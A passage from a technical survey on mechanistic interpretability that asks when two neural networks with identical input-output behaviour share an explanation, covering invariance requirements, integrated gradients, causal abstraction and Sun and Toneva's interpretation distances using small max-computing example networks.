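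Even where a finite protocol is enough in principle, it can require more precision than is practical. In Konda's stacks of softmax layers, derivatives at the zero input contain no information about the last score matrix until degree 3, 7, 19 and 55 for depths of one to four, respectively. When tokens differ from their average by about 0.1, the fourth layer's first contribution to the average has a factor of 0.1⁵⁴, while standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. The loss need not be this extreme for inputs with more widely spread tokens, but the proof does not provide a numerically stable way to recover the deeper layers.

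## Invariance as a requirement on explanations

A network's complete input-output behaviour may not fully determine its mechanism, as f and g show. One response is to require explanations to omit the undetermined part, so that networks with the same behaviour always receive the same explanation. Several research programmes have adopted some version of this requirement, but they differ in what they count as an explanation and in which changes to a network should leave the explanation unchanged.

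### The factorisation argument

Let E be a method that assigns an explanation E(N) to every network N in some collection, and let F(N) be the function that N computes. Suppose that E gives the same explanation to any two networks that compute the same function. Then there is exactly one map Ē from these functions to explanations such that

E(N) = Ē(F(N)) for every network N.

To prove this, take any function φ computed by some network N in the collection, and set Ē(φ) = E(N). The choice of N doesn't matter, because any other network N′ that computes φ has E(N′) = E(N) by assumption. Ē is unique because the equation E(N) = Ē(F(N)) fixes its value at every such φ. Conversely, any method of the form Ē(F(N)) gives functionally equivalent networks the same explanation. Mathematicians say that E factors through F.

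An explanation of this kind contains no information beyond the network's input-output behaviour. Someone with a complete table of inputs and outputs could in principle work it out, although reading the weights may be much quicker. For example, the crease of the maximum along a = b is easy to find from the weights of f, but it is a property of the function.

Explanations that meet the requirement can still refer to internal states. For example, one could explain every finite-state machine by the smallest machine with the same behaviour, so the four-state parity machine would get the same explanation as the two-state switch. Lee and Kondor likewise look for hidden structure that all realisations of a behaviour share. But the requirement does rule out explaining f as "start with a and add any amount by which b exceeds a", because g would need the same explanation, which is false of g.

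Some methods give explanations that change correspondingly when the network is reparameterised. If we swap neurons 3 and 7, for example, the explanation refers to neuron 7 where it used to refer to neuron 3. These methods become invariant if we treat explanations that differ only in such labels as the same explanation. We could do this for f and g only by treating "start with a" and "start with b" as the same explanation, and whether they are the same is the point in dispute.

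### Three strengths of the requirement

The proof uses nothing about F except that it assigns one value to each network. It therefore also works for the trace T_P(N), and for the set of all networks that the architecture's symmetries can turn N into. This gives three requirements:

- Symmetry invariance: networks that differ only by the architecture's symmetries, such as swaps and rescalings, get the same explanation.
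- Functional invariance: networks that compute the same function get the same explanation.
- Trace invariance: networks with the same trace under a fixed protocol P get the same explanation.

If P records only outputs, trace invariance implies functional invariance, which implies symmetry invariance.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses the terms "orbit" and "fibre" for the classes involved. An orbit contains all the rewrites of a network that a group of symmetries can produce, and a fibre contains everything that a map sends to the same value. Each fibre of the map used in that paper is a single orbit, but a fibre of the map from networks to functions can contain many orbits.

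The ordinary three-neuron networks for the maximum illustrate this. Each hidden neuron has a product, its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this product, and swapping neurons only reorders the products, so the unordered list of products is a symmetry-invariant explanation. For f, which is relu(a) − relu(−a) + relu(b − a), the list is (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 1). Rescaling the last neuron gives h, which has the same list. For g, the list is (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, −1). Symmetry invariance therefore allows f and g to have different explanations. Functional invariance requires them to have the same explanation because both compute the maximum, and so does trace invariance under any protocol that records only outputs. If such a protocol consists of the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), f must also share its explanation with m, which computes the minimum.

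This conclusion about symmetry invariance depends on the architecture and on which transformations one admits. If the network has adjustable pass-through weights, reversing a neuron is itself a symmetry, and f and g are in the same orbit. A transformation that swaps the weights of f and g and leaves every other weight setting unchanged also meets the formal definition of a symmetry. Admitting all such artificial swaps would make symmetry invariance the same as functional invariance.

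All three requirements group ReLU networks in the same way if the networks meet the condition of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues on a set of inputs Ω and if Ω is the protocol.

The requirements can also differ for transformers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) rescales the residual stream by a different factor after each block of layers. Each block normalises its input, so the network still computes the same function. Its architecture changes slightly, because carrying the stream from one block to the next now requires a multiplication that the standard architecture has no weight for. The matrices that relate changes at each block to changes at the last block grow or shrink by different factors. Comparing their sizes across depth can therefore reveal something about the implementation rather than the function.

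One could also require something weaker than functional invariance. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) recommends explaining what recurs across training runs, in particular low-dimensional subspaces that are necessary and sufficient for the task. This requires invariance only across the networks that training produces. If training always led to f rather than g, "start with a" would meet this requirement.

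### Implementation invariance in feature attribution

Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to one output, compared with the output on a neutral baseline such as a black image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made functional invariance an axiom for such methods and called it implementation invariance. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, which does not involve implementation details. If two weight settings compute the same function, which one training reaches may depend on the initialisation, and this should not change the attributions.

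The gradient of the output with respect to the inputs satisfies the axiom because it depends only on the function. Software computes it backwards through the layers, but by the chain rule the result is the same however the function is split into layers. Gradients violate another axiom, sensitivity, which requires that if changing a single input changes the output, that input must receive a nonzero attribution. The function 1 − relu(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, yet its gradient at x = 2 is zero.

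DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid this problem by passing credit back through the layers with other rules. DeepLift's basic rule replaces the slope of each neuron with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks for which this breaks implementation invariance:

N₁(x, y) = relu(relu(x) − 1 − relu(y))

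N₂(x, y) = relu(relu(x − 1) − relu(y)).

If x is at least 1, the sums inside the outer relu are equal. If x is less than 1, neither sum is positive, so both outputs are 0. The networks are therefore functionally equivalent.

Both outputs rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1). In N₁, the inner sum rises from −1 to 1, so the outer neuron passes back half of each contribution. The term relu(x) contributes 3 and the term −relu(y) contributes −1, so x receives 1.5 and y receives −0.5. In N₂, the inner sum rises from 0 to 1, so the outer neuron passes back each contribution in full. The term relu(x − 1) contributes 2 and the term −relu(y) contributes −1, so x receives 2 and y receives −1. LRP also treats the two networks differently.

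Sundararajan and colleagues argue that invariance fails because the chain rule does not generally hold for ratios of finite changes. In a chain with one number at each step, these ratios multiply correctly because the intermediate changes cancel. The chain rule can fail when several inputs meet in one neuron and another nonlinear step follows. The networks f and g have only one hidden layer, and DeepLift's basic rule gives them the same attributions.

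Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients instead. This method follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

For both N₁ and N₂, the line consists of the points (3α, α). The output is zero up to α = ½, and after that the gradient is (1, −1). The attributions are therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5. They add up to the total change in output, as they always do for this method.

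More than one attribution method satisfies implementation invariance. Shapley–Shubik attribution, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, depends only on the function the network computes, as integrated gradients do. It switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. Take max(a, b) at (2, 5) with baseline (0, 0). If a is switched first, a adds 2 and b adds 3. If b is switched first, b adds 5 and a adds nothing. The averages are 1 for a and 4 for b, whereas integrated gradients give 0 and 5. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same comparison for the minimum and call preferring either result "somewhat subjective". The attributions also depend on the baseline. With baseline (3, 0), integrated gradients give −0.5 for a and 2.5 for b.

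Even gradients can depend on the implementation where a = b, because the maximum has no gradient there. With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), every point on the line between them has a = b. Software usually sets the slope of relu at zero to 0, so it would compute a gradient of (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. Integrated gradients would then give all the credit to a in f and to b in g. The method's guarantees assume a function that is differentiable almost everywhere, but the maximum is not differentiable at any point on this line.

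Implementation invariance is now a standard assumption in attribution theory. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) builds it in by defining attributions for functions rather than networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists it as the first axiom. It states that SHAP (which builds on Shapley values) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) satisfy the axiom, while DeepLift and LRP do not.

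A more recent criticism is that functional invariance is too weak. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas points out that two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. For example, x and x + sin(2πx) agree at every whole number, where their slopes are 1 and 1 + 2π. Gradient-based attributions therefore fail trace invariance, and two models that no test on the protocol can distinguish may get conflicting explanations. Srinivas recommends training models to be smooth, which makes their gradients less arbitrary but changes the model to suit the method of explanation.

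Attributions also leave out how the network combines its inputs, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge, but they can still help researchers find a flaw inside the network. In a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, several atoms received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs of atoms. Attribution could reveal this flaw because the flaw affected the function the network computes.

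### Coordinate-free interpretability

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to explain a network's internal states that does not depend on the coordinates used to describe them. A network can be treated as a sequence of states, where layer Lᵢ turns the state xᵢ into xᵢ₊₁. Any reversible map cᵢ gives new coordinates x′ᵢ = cᵢ(xᵢ) for a state. The network works as before if each layer becomes cᵢ₊₁ ∘ Lᵢ ∘ cᵢ⁻¹, which converts the state back to its original coordinates, applies the layer and converts the result to the new coordinates. A coordinate-free explanation is the same for both descriptions. Because the new coordinates may be nonlinear, the requirement covers many changes that no weight setting of the original architecture could produce.

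Few properties of a single layer survive such changes. Near any given point, the only one that does is the rank of the layer's matrix of first derivatives, which is the number of independent directions that pass through the layer. If a layer reduces 512 numbers to a 22-dimensional summary, it does so in any coordinates. For a layer with finitely many states, the sizes of the groups that it merges also survive. A map that sends 1, 2 and 3 to one value and 4 and 5 to another merges groups of three and two, and no relabelling turns it into a map that merges groups of four and one. For continuous states, topological properties survive, such as whether the states with a given output form a line or a circle.

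More survives a change of coordinates if the network's inputs keep their original ones. Reversible changes never merge two states or split one, so they preserve which inputs lead to the same state in each layer. This is enough to distinguish f from g. The three hidden neurons of f have the values 5, 0 and 0 on both (5, 2) and (5, 1), while those of g have the values 2, 0 and 3 on the first input and 1, 0 and 4 on the second. When a is larger than b, the hidden values of f don't depend on b, but those of g do. Coordinate-free interpretability therefore lacks functional invariance, although it permits far more changes than swaps and rescalings.

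The main objection to requiring invariance is that it discards structure that explanations need. Wentworth's own example is sparsity, meaning that each part depends on only a few others. If any coordinates are allowed, one can always choose some in which the layers are sparse, so finding sparsity is uninformative. He guessed that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability, and looked for ways to restrict the coordinates, for example by using the data or the distribution of initial weights.

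Srinivas concludes more sceptically from the same freedom that features inside a network are arbitrary unless training or the architecture makes them otherwise. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) presents a simple classification task for which a one-layer transformer can implement the optimal rule in infinitely many ways, so decoding the transformer's internal states need not reveal anything meaningful.

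*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) removes some of the freedom in how a network is parameterised by changing the network itself. It studies transformers that learn to classify from examples in their input. Such a transformer could run the same algorithm while rotating its intermediate results differently at every layer, so the paper imposes the task's symmetries inside each layer. The method draws a new random transformation each time the network runs, because the weights could absorb a fixed one.

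### Removing what the data do not use

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the data to decide which changes should not matter. They compare any weight setting θ with the network's actual setting θ* by the average squared difference between their outputs on the n inputs of the training set:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ |F_θ(x) − F_θ*(x)|².

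This "behavioral loss" is zero exactly when the two settings are trace equivalent under the protocol consisting of the training inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues also allow losses up to some small ε, because they regard a trained network as an algorithm plus noise and think the noise doesn't need explaining.

Bushnaq and colleagues then count how many parameters the behaviour requires. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weight settings with a loss below ε. The effective parameter count is 2ε · d log V(ε)/dε. If k weights matter and each adds a squared term to the loss, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(k/2) and the count is k. In other cases the count can depend on ε. For a single weight w with the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the count is about ½ when ε is well above 0.0001 and about 1 when ε is well below. They leave the choice of ε open, but suggest basing it on the question being asked, for instance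 on how much training runs differ from one another.

Unnecessary parameters can arise in three ways. The values in a layer may be linearly dependent across the data. For example, if a neuron is never active, its outgoing weights can take any value. The gradients may also be linearly dependent, so that some direction in the layer does not affect the output. Finally, several ReLU neurons may be active on exactly the same inputs, so they act together as a linear step and their weights can be mixed in many ways without changing the result.

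To remove the first two, they describe each layer in an "interaction basis". They compute one matrix from the layer's values and another from the gradients of the output with respect to those values, both averaged over the data. They choose coordinates in which both matrices are diagonal and drop every direction whose diagonal entry is zero in either matrix. The result is the same, up to reflections, under any invertible linear change of the layer's coordinates, unless some eigenvalues coincide.

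For the three-neuron networks, this removes more than one might want. The output is a fixed weighted sum of the hidden values, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. The interaction basis keeps only that direction, and the value along it is the output, max(a, b), in both f and g. This removes the difference between the two mechanisms and any account of how either network finds the maximum.

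An explanation that depends on data can also be wrong about inputs outside that data. If the data consist of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the third neuron of f is always zero on them. An explanation that leaves out unused parts then describes a network that returns a, which is wrong on (2, 5). Bushnaq and colleagues answer that training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes unused ones towards zero, so the network would ignore directions absent from the training data. This answer does not help an investigator whose protocol is smaller than the training set.

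The strongest objection is practical. To derive the basis, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that they can average values and gradients independently and treat layers separately. A variant gave sparse, modular and interpretable descriptions of toy models, but they report that it was "much less useful when applied to LLMs".

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) instead defines mechanisms as vectors in the space of weights. Swapping neurons or rescaling their weights changes such a vector, so even invariance to these symmetries requires treating the old and new vectors as the same mechanism.

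### Symmetries between a model and its user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, use "symmetry" differently, to mean a condition on how a model relates to a particular person. They start with a model that maps inputs to output probabilities, a set of mental models the person can reason with, and a translation between the model's terms and the person's.

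The first condition, inference equivariance, requires that translating the input and then predicting the output with a mental model gives the same result as running the network and then translating its output. Nobody can check this for every input, since there are already 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Information invariance therefore requires a much smaller summary that keeps everything in the input that helps predict the output.

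Concept-closure invariance requires translations to preserve meaning. Translating "black" as "noir" keeps the set of objects the word applies to, while translating it as "un" does not. Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class the person can reason about. The paper's example is a probabilistic version of "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot reproduce it, but a researcher who also understands piecewise-linear functions can.

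The conditions do not involve a group acting on the weights. When they are applied to the map from concepts to outputs, they depend only on what the network computes, so for any user, f and g either both satisfy them or both fail them. Someone who knows how to pick the larger of two numbers can predict the outputs of both. Barbiero and colleagues agree that predicting a model's outputs is not enough to understand its internal behaviour, so they introduce structural invariance. But f and g compute the same piecewise-linear function, so structural invariance cannot distinguish them either.

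The paper responds to three objections. The first is that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability can exist, because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of the four conditions explicitly refer to the user. The second is that symmetries may not capture everything, since properties such as simplicity have no agreed formal definition. They reply that one can refine the framework or add symmetries as needed. The third is that the mathematics may put off many researchers, but they reply that each condition has an intuitive example.

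The second reply is a large concession, because the paper's central hypothesis is that these four conditions suffice. An earlier paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), has a related weakness. It acknowledges that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user, so the definition is informative only if it restricts which translations and users count.

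*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) derives three symmetries under transformations of the inputs, for users with a fixed vocabulary and limited computing power. One requires the output to stay the same whenever the user's concepts stay the same. For example, if a model bases the answer "apple" on "small" and "round", changing the picture's background should not change the answer. Different assumptions about the user lead to different symmetries, which the paper compares to getting a different geometry by changing Euclid's postulates.

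### Explanations that must agree with the parts

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue against explanations based on input-output behaviour alone, because these describe what a model does and not how. Their framework separates a model's syntax, a diagram of its components and connections, from its semantics, the functions that the components compute. They write ⟦c⟧ for the function that component c computes. An interpretation then consists of two maps: I_S assigns explanations to components, and I_C assigns explanations to functions. The two must agree:

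I_S(c) = I_C(⟦c⟧) for every component c.

This is the factorisation equation applied to components instead of whole networks. It implies that components with the same function receive the same explanation, even if they work differently inside. Gauderis and colleagues consider it a flaw that purely semantic interpretations can give the same explanation to components with different implementations, but their own condition requires this whenever the functions are identical. An interpretation therefore shows how a model works only down to the level of the components in the diagram.

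If each neuron is a component, f and g can receive different explanations because their neurons compute different functions. But f and h can too, although their neurons differ only in scale. Gauderis and colleagues also require compositional faithfulness, which means that one can reconstruct each component's function from its explanation, up to an error ε. This rules out empty explanations such as "a mathematical function". If ε is zero, the neurons of f and h must also have different explanations, unless the error measure ignores scale. The framework lacks even symmetry invariance in this respect.

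When ε is positive, accurate explanations of the parts do not guarantee an accurate explanation of the whole. If each of ten successive components doubles any difference in its input, an error of 0.01 in the first component's input grows to about 10 in the last component's output.

Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest faithful interpretation. They also let the investigator search for a better diagram by restructuring the model into simpler parts while preserving its input-output behaviour. This is in tension with their case against behavioural explanation. If the search could reach every diagram with the same behaviour and always found the shortest explanation, then by the factorisation argument the result would depend on behaviour alone, except where explanations tie for shortest. In practice, the search starts from one model and may stop early, so the original structure can still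 influence the result.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) assesses whether two interpretations are equivalent by comparing the sets of circuits that implement them.

The proposals give different verdicts on the three-neuron networks:

| Proposal | Changes that leave the explanation alone | f and g | f and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Any that preserve the function, except on creases | Same | Same |
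| Coordinate-free interpretability | Reversible changes of hidden coordinates | Different | Same |
| Interaction basis | Invertible linear maps within a layer | Same | Same |
| Four user symmetries | Any that preserve the map from concepts to outputs | Same | Same |
| Compositional interpretation, one part per neuron, ε = 0 | Replacing a part with another that computes the same function | Different | Different |

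### Explanations over a fixed protocol

No published work appears to define an explanation explicitly as a function of a network's trace under a fixed protocol. The quotient space of Roy and colleagues comes closest in form, but they use it to estimate uncertainty. Barez and colleagues' definition of behavioural interpretability sets the scope of a field but does not specify when two networks should receive the same explanation.

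Some existing methods are trace invariant. For two inputs, Shapley–Shubik attribution uses only four outputs. To explain max(a, b) at (2, 5) with baseline (0, 0), it uses the values at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 5). Any other function with the outputs 0, 2, 5 and 5 at these points gets the same attributions, whatever it does elsewhere. With n inputs, the protocol consists of all 2ⁿ combinations of actual and baseline values, which is far too many for an image. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that some of these combinations may be unlike the training data, in which case the attributions would depend on outputs that are of no interest.

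Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) come close to a general definition in *Position*. They want researchers to specify the quantity they want to identify, the interventions they use, and each class of hypotheses that their evidence cannot tell apart. The evidence identifies the quantity up to these classes if the quantity is constant within each class and differs between classes. The first condition is trace invariance, with the permitted interactions as the protocol. The second also requires the explanation to preserve everything the trace contains.

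Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. For language models, the interactions they consider include editing internal values, so their protocols can record more than ordinary outputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes a similar approach to the theory of consciousness. It first groups a system's states by their future behaviour, as Myhill and Nerode did, and then separates states that respond differently to some permitted intervention.

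A definition based on outputs alone would need a rule for choosing an explanation from a trace. A natural candidate is the simplest network that fits. Suppose that simplicity means having few hidden neurons and that pass-through connections are free. For the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), with outputs 0 and 1, returning a fits without any hidden neurons, and so does returning b. Adding (2, 5), with output 5, leaves only returning b. Adding (5, 2), also with output 5, rules out every network without hidden neurons. With one neuron, f and g both fit, but so does

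k(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + 0.3 relu(a + b − 2),

which depends only on the sum of the inputs. The rule must therefore report a set of networks or break ties in some further way. Adding (0, 4) removes k, whose output there is 2.6 instead of 4. No input separates f from g, so the definition must either list both or count them as one explanation.

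## Definitions of sameness that allow interventions inside the network

Since f and g give the same output on every input, an experimenter can tell them apart only by inspecting or changing their internals. A protocol can allow this if each entry consists of an input and an intervention, a change the experimenter makes while the network runs. The simplest intervention sets a hidden neuron to a chosen number and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

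On the input (2, 5), setting the neuron to 0 changes the output of f from 5 to 2, because f then adds nothing to a. The output of g stays at 5, because its neuron was already 0. So f and g now have different traces. Unfortunately, so do f and its rescaled copy h, because setting the neuron to 1 gives 2 + 1 = 3 in f and 2 + ½ = 2.5 in h.

An interchange intervention avoids this problem. The investigator runs the network on a second input, the source, and copies the neuron's value into the run on the original input, the base. With (1, 2) as the source, the neuron's value is 1 in f and 2 in h. Copying these values into the run on (2, 5) gives 2 + 1 = 3 in f and 2 + ½ × 2 = 3 in h. The results match because the smaller outgoing weight in h offsets the larger copied value. For a base (a, b) and a source (a′, b′), both f and h return a + relu(b′ − a′), while g returns b + relu(a′ − b′).

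| Intervention on the input (2, 5) | f | h | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Set the neuron to 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Set the neuron to 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Copy its value from (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Copy its value from (5, 2) | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A symmetry of the network can change the result of an interchange intervention. In an attention head, for example, rotating the value vector can change the result of copying its first coordinate, though not the result of copying the whole vector. But copying the whole hidden state can be uninformative. In the three-neuron versions of f and g, which have no pass-through connection, copying all three hidden values gives the source's output, max(a′, b′), in both networks. An informative intervention changes only part of the state, so the investigator has to decide what counts as a part and, when comparing two networks, which parts correspond.

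The number of runs grows quickly with the number of inputs and neurons. With 100 inputs there are 10,000 pairs of base and source, and a layer of ten neurons has 1,023 non-empty sets of neurons to copy, so testing one small layer takes over ten million runs. Many of these runs also put the network in a state that no input produces. For example, copying from (5, 2) makes g return 8 on (2, 5), which is larger than either number. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that such experiments can support claims about what an intervention does under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the investigator has found the mechanism.

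### Causal models and causal abstraction

We can say what an intervention reveals about an algorithm only if our description of the algorithm also allows interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal models for this. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables, called its parents. A hard intervention replaces some of these mechanisms with constants. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs. The algorithm "start with a" is a smaller causal model with inputs a and b, an intermediate variable D = max(0, b − a), and the output a + D.

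Causal abstraction relates a detailed model L to a simpler model H. It requires a map τ from states of L to states of H and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H such that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here Lᵢ is L after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must therefore give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of H has its own group of variables in L and a map from the group's values to its own. Some variables of L may belong to no group.

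The algorithm "start with a" is a constructive abstraction of both f and h. D equals the neuron's value in f and half the neuron's value in h. Setting the neuron in h to 1 therefore corresponds to setting D to ½, and both interventions give 2.5 on (2, 5). The algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of g with D assigned to the neuron. D is 3 on (2, 5) and 1 on (2, 3), but the neuron in g is 0 on both inputs, so D cannot be a function of the neuron's value.

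Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore apply a translation, a reversible map from the network's variables to new ones, before looking for a constructive abstraction. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class C of permitted translations. They cite a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched. No grouping of its neurons matched the expected algorithm, but rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal it.

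Translations can also account for parameter symmetries. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that reversible translations can be chained with other abstractions, so an abstraction of a network also applies to a reparameterised copy. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many published versions of causal abstraction are special cases of one definition.

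Whether f and g implement the same algorithm can depend on the class C. Suppose we replace e, the neuron's value in g, with the new variable d = e + b − a, which is a linear and reversible translation. Since e = relu(a − b), d equals relu(b − a), and the output b + e equals a + d. The translated version of g is therefore exactly "start with a". Setting d to 1 on (2, 5) means setting e to −2, which gives 5 − 2 = 3, just as in f. But a ReLU neuron never has the value −2, and the value of e that corresponds to d = 1 depends on the input.

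This translation mixes the inputs with the hidden neuron. If translations may act only within a layer, no translation makes g implement "start with a". The hidden layer of g, including the pass-through connection, holds the pair (b, e), which is (5, 0) on both (2, 5) and (3, 5). With D copied from (1, 2), "start with a" must return 3 on one of these inputs and 4 on the other, but the same change to the same hidden state can't produce both answers. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit that likewise matches an algorithm only after a translation that requires complicated interventions, and ask whether one would want to say the circuit implements the algorithm.

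### Comparing sets of implementations

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva use it to define when two algorithmic explanations are the same. They fix a task S, which is a set of inputs, and describe a network h on S in three ways. (In this subsection h stands for any network.)

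Sun and Toneva define a circuit as a causal model that has real-valued hidden variables and gives the same output as the network on every input in S. Other researchers often require a circuit to be as small as possible, but Sun and Toneva do not, because finding a smallest circuit is computationally intractable. A model that computes h in a single step therefore counts as a circuit.

A representation condenses a circuit into a chain of vectors v₁, …, v_L, each computed from the one before. For each vector, there must be linear maps Aₖ and Bₖ, neither of which can lengthen a vector, such that

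‖Aₖvₖ − h‖ < δ and ‖Bₖh − vₖ‖ < δ.

The vector must therefore nearly determine the output, and the output must nearly determine the vector.

An interpretation is a causal model that abstracts a circuit and whose output differs from the circuit's by at most η on S. Its variables may be symbols instead of numbers. Sun and Toneva define its implementations for a fixed set of network variables, which amounts to a fixed architecture, and a fixed class Π of alignments, which are the permitted maps from the network's variables to the interpretation's. An implementation is any choice of functions for the network's variables that the interpretation abstracts, to within η, under some alignment in Π. Different weight settings can produce these functions.

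Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same set of implementations, even if they are worded differently. To measure how far two interpretations are from equivalence, Sun and Toneva first measure the distance between two implementations by how much their internal values differ on S. The distance between two interpretations, d_interp, is the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations, which is the greatest distance from an implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other. The interpretive compression κ of an interpretation is the diameter of its set, the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. It is large when the interpretation leaves out much of what distinguishes its implementations.

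The maximum gives a small example. Suppose the pass-through weights are adjustable and the neuron may be scaled by any factor c between 1 and 2. The distance between two implementations is the largest difference in the neuron's value on the inputs (2, 5) and (5, 2). On these inputs, the neuron's values are (3c, 0) in implementations of "start with a" and (0, 3c) in implementations of "start with b". In each set, the implementations with c = 1 and c = 2 are 3 apart, so the set's compression is 3. The implementation with the values (6, 0) is at distance 6 from the other set, and none is farther, so d_interp = 6.

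If c could be any positive number, the two compressions and the distance would all be infinite, even though rescaling does not affect either algorithm. If we instead record only whether the neuron is active, both compressions are 0 and the distance is 1. The definition therefore gives sensible results only with a suitable measure of distance between implementations.

### Why the level of abstraction has to be fixed

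One might hope to define sameness of algorithms without first choosing variables and alignments. Sun and Toneva prove that this fails for any two networks with the same outputs on S. Both networks have the one-step model as an abstraction, so they share an explanation if any level of abstraction will do. There is also always a third network that has circuits of both as abstractions, because it can run the two side by side and average their outputs. For f and g, this gives

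(a + b)/2 + ½relu(b − a) + ½relu(a − b),

which also computes the maximum. Intervening on the f part changes that part's own result exactly as it would in f. The final output changes by only half as much, so the match depends on comparing f's output with an intermediate value of the combined network.

The third part of the theorem concerns circuits with at least one unused variable. A single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers, so a translation can pack all the working variables of one circuit into the unused variable of another. Without limits on the alignments, any two such circuits with the same outputs are translations of each other. Two algorithms then count as the same exactly when their outputs agree on S, which is trace equivalence. Sun and Toneva conclude that an interpretation must come with a fixed level of abstraction. They accept that one network can then have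 many interpretations and that many networks can share one interpretation, as an enumeration study by Méloux and colleagues had also found.

The choice of Π can make the definition extremely strict or extremely loose. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and Π contains only the identity, only that circuit implements it. If the interpretation is the one-step model and Π contains every alignment, every circuit with the right outputs implements it.

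### What representations reveal about the distance

The set of implementations is usually too large to list, so Sun and Toneva relate d_interp to a measurable distance between representations, d_repr. This is the error that remains after the best linear map from one network's hidden vectors to the other's, in whichever direction the error is larger. The maps may rotate or shrink vectors but not lengthen them, so rotating a network's hidden vectors doesn't change d_repr, but rescaling them can.

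Both bounds assume that the two networks' outputs differ by less than Δ on S and that their representations have errors δ₁ and δ₂. For the upper bound, the distance between implementations must depend only on certain observable internal values, which the representations recover to within ω. At least one implementation of the second interpretation in the first network's architecture must also have a representation with error δ₁. Then

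d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

To prove this, Sun and Toneva choose one implementation from each set. Any other member of a set lies within κ₁ or κ₂ of the chosen one, and the remaining terms bound the distance between the chosen pair. The bound is useful only if both compressions are small. For example, two identical sets with compression 3 have distance 0, but the bound is at least 6.

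The lower bound also assumes that a small change in the first network's circuit produces a proportionately small change in its representation, with a factor of at most Lip. It states that

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)) / (Lip + 1).

Sun and Toneva conclude from this that a large difference in representations implies a difference in interpretation. However, a lemma they use in the proof shows that d_repr is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ under the same assumptions. The numerator is therefore never positive, and since distances are never negative, the lower bound adds no information.

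This happens because of how a representation is defined. If outputs nearly determine the hidden vectors of both networks, then two networks with nearly equal outputs must have similar hidden vectors, whatever their algorithms. The network f fits this definition poorly. Its hidden vector is (2, 3) on the input (2, 5) and (5, 0) on (5, 2), but its output is 5 on both, so any estimate of the hidden vector from the output is off by at least 2.1 on one of these inputs. For such networks δ is large and the upper bound is loose. The support for Sun and Toneva's algorithm for detecting equivalence is therefore mainly experimental, and it comes from networks with known mechanisms.

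### Alignment maps that can match anything

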